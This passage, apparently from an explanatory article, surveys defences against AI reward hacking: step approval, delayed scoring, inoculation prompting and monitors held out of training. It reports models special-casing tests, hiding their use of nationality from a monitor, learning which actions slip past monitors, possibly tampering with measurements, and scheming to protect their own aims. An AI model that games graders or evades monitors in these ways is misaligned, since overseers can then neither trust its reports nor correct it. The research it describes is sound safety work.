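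Step approval does not prevent cheating that takes only one step. The model could still write a program that recognises each test and prints the expected answer. A judge who sees only part of the work would also reward whatever looks good. Using step approval also means giving up strategies that a judge would not understand in advance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat a champion using a move that experts first took for a blunder, and step approval would probably have discouraged that move. Farquhar and colleagues therefore present the method as preparation for much more capable systems and don't recommend it for current ones.

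The judge must also base its approval on what it expects to happen, without any information about what happened next. When the researchers instead based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model then made, the model began to hide nationality in its summaries again.

### Waiting for the long-term result

The opposite approach is to score work after its long-term results are known. Mallen suggests this in his Redwood Research essay on the risks of fitness-seeking, as a way to get better work from systems that make an effort only where someone might check their work.

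For example, a shop could score an agent's security review when it arrives and again a year later, when the shop knows whether criminals got in. A polished report that ignored the one weak component might then lose reward. To avoid waiting a year, the shop could use a chain of forecasts. Each month's score would be the following month's forecast of the final result, and only the last score would depend on what happened. If each forecast is right on average, the first score is too.

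Mallen has not tested this, and it has weaknesses. A careless review could still score well if a year happens to pass without problems. An agent could also tamper with the later measurement, which he warns might have worse consequences than tampering with a short-term score. He would therefore not make long-term results the main incentive. A promised future score, like a promise of guaranteed reward, also works only if the system believes it.

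Delayed scoring gives the judge better information, but it rewards anything that improves the later measurement, including methods nobody understands. Step approval avoids this by withholding that information from the judge. Delayed scoring seems best for work whose results are hard to fake, such as weather forecasting, while step approval suits plans that a person can follow but whose results a system could manipulate.

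### Telling a model that the shortcut is allowed

Developers will never find every case in which cheating scores well. Inoculation prompting is meant to limit what a model learns from the cases they miss. During training, developers use the prompt to tell the model that the shortcut is allowed, for instance that it may pass the tests by any means. A model that writes code to handle a test as a special case is then following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't train it to ignore what its developers want. In live use, developers leave the permission out and hope that the model will still follow instructions.

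As mentioned earlier, models that learn to cheat misbehave less in other ways if their developers told them the cheating was acceptable. Mallen considers the method promising because it could keep working as companies do more reinforcement learning. But the model still learns how to cheat, and developers rely on it to behave well without the permission it saw throughout training. He suggests adding a smaller amount of carefully supervised training without the permission, so that the model is also rewarded for honest work under normal instructions.

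Apollo researchers expect inoculation prompting, which gives a model permission to do what the grader rewards, to slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it. The permission removes the conflict between what developers want and what the grader rewards, but the model can still earn more reward by working out how the grader scores. If the model had not noticed a conflict, the researchers think the permission might even speed up the growth, presumably because it draws attention to the grader. They present all this as a hypothesis and list the question among open problems.

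Mallen also worries that the method could make a capable model better at protecting aims its developers don't want. Developers use it so that the model can do whatever scores well in training while keeping its original aims. A schemer does the same thing, and the model could be practising it throughout training.

### Keeping some checks out of training

A check gives less information once developers train a model to pass it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 trained agents cheat, and a monitor catches 180 of them. Of the 820 agents that pass, 20 cheat, or about 2%. Then suppose the developers train the agents against the monitor until it flags none of them. If half of the 180 become honest and the other half learn to avoid detection, all 1,000 agents pass and 110 of them cheat, or 11%. A different monitor that also catches 90% of cheats, and that the developers kept out of training, would still find about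 99 of the 110.

The loan experiment shows why a separate check matters. During training, a monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and the model with ordinary training almost never triggered it. The model was still using nationality, but Farquhar and colleagues discovered this only after they changed the nationality in each application and saw its decisions get worse. The penalty may not have taught the model to hide this, though. In one run they accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid its use of nationality, probably because it was already reluctant to mention the subject.

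Mallen expects the problem to become more serious when companies train agents on live use. If an agent loses reward whenever a monitor blocks it, it can learn by trial and error which actions the monitor lets through. He still wants developers to improve the checks used in training, because a model trained on a poor reward learns bad behaviour from the start. A company therefore has to decide which good checks to train on and which to keep out of training. Those it keeps out are most useful if they work differently from the rest. For example, it might train on test results and automated review, and save a close examination by outside experts for deciding whether to release the model.

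A check held in reserve can become less reliable even if its score never enters the reward. If developers change the training each time a model fails the experts' examination and stop when one passes, they are still selecting for models that pass it.
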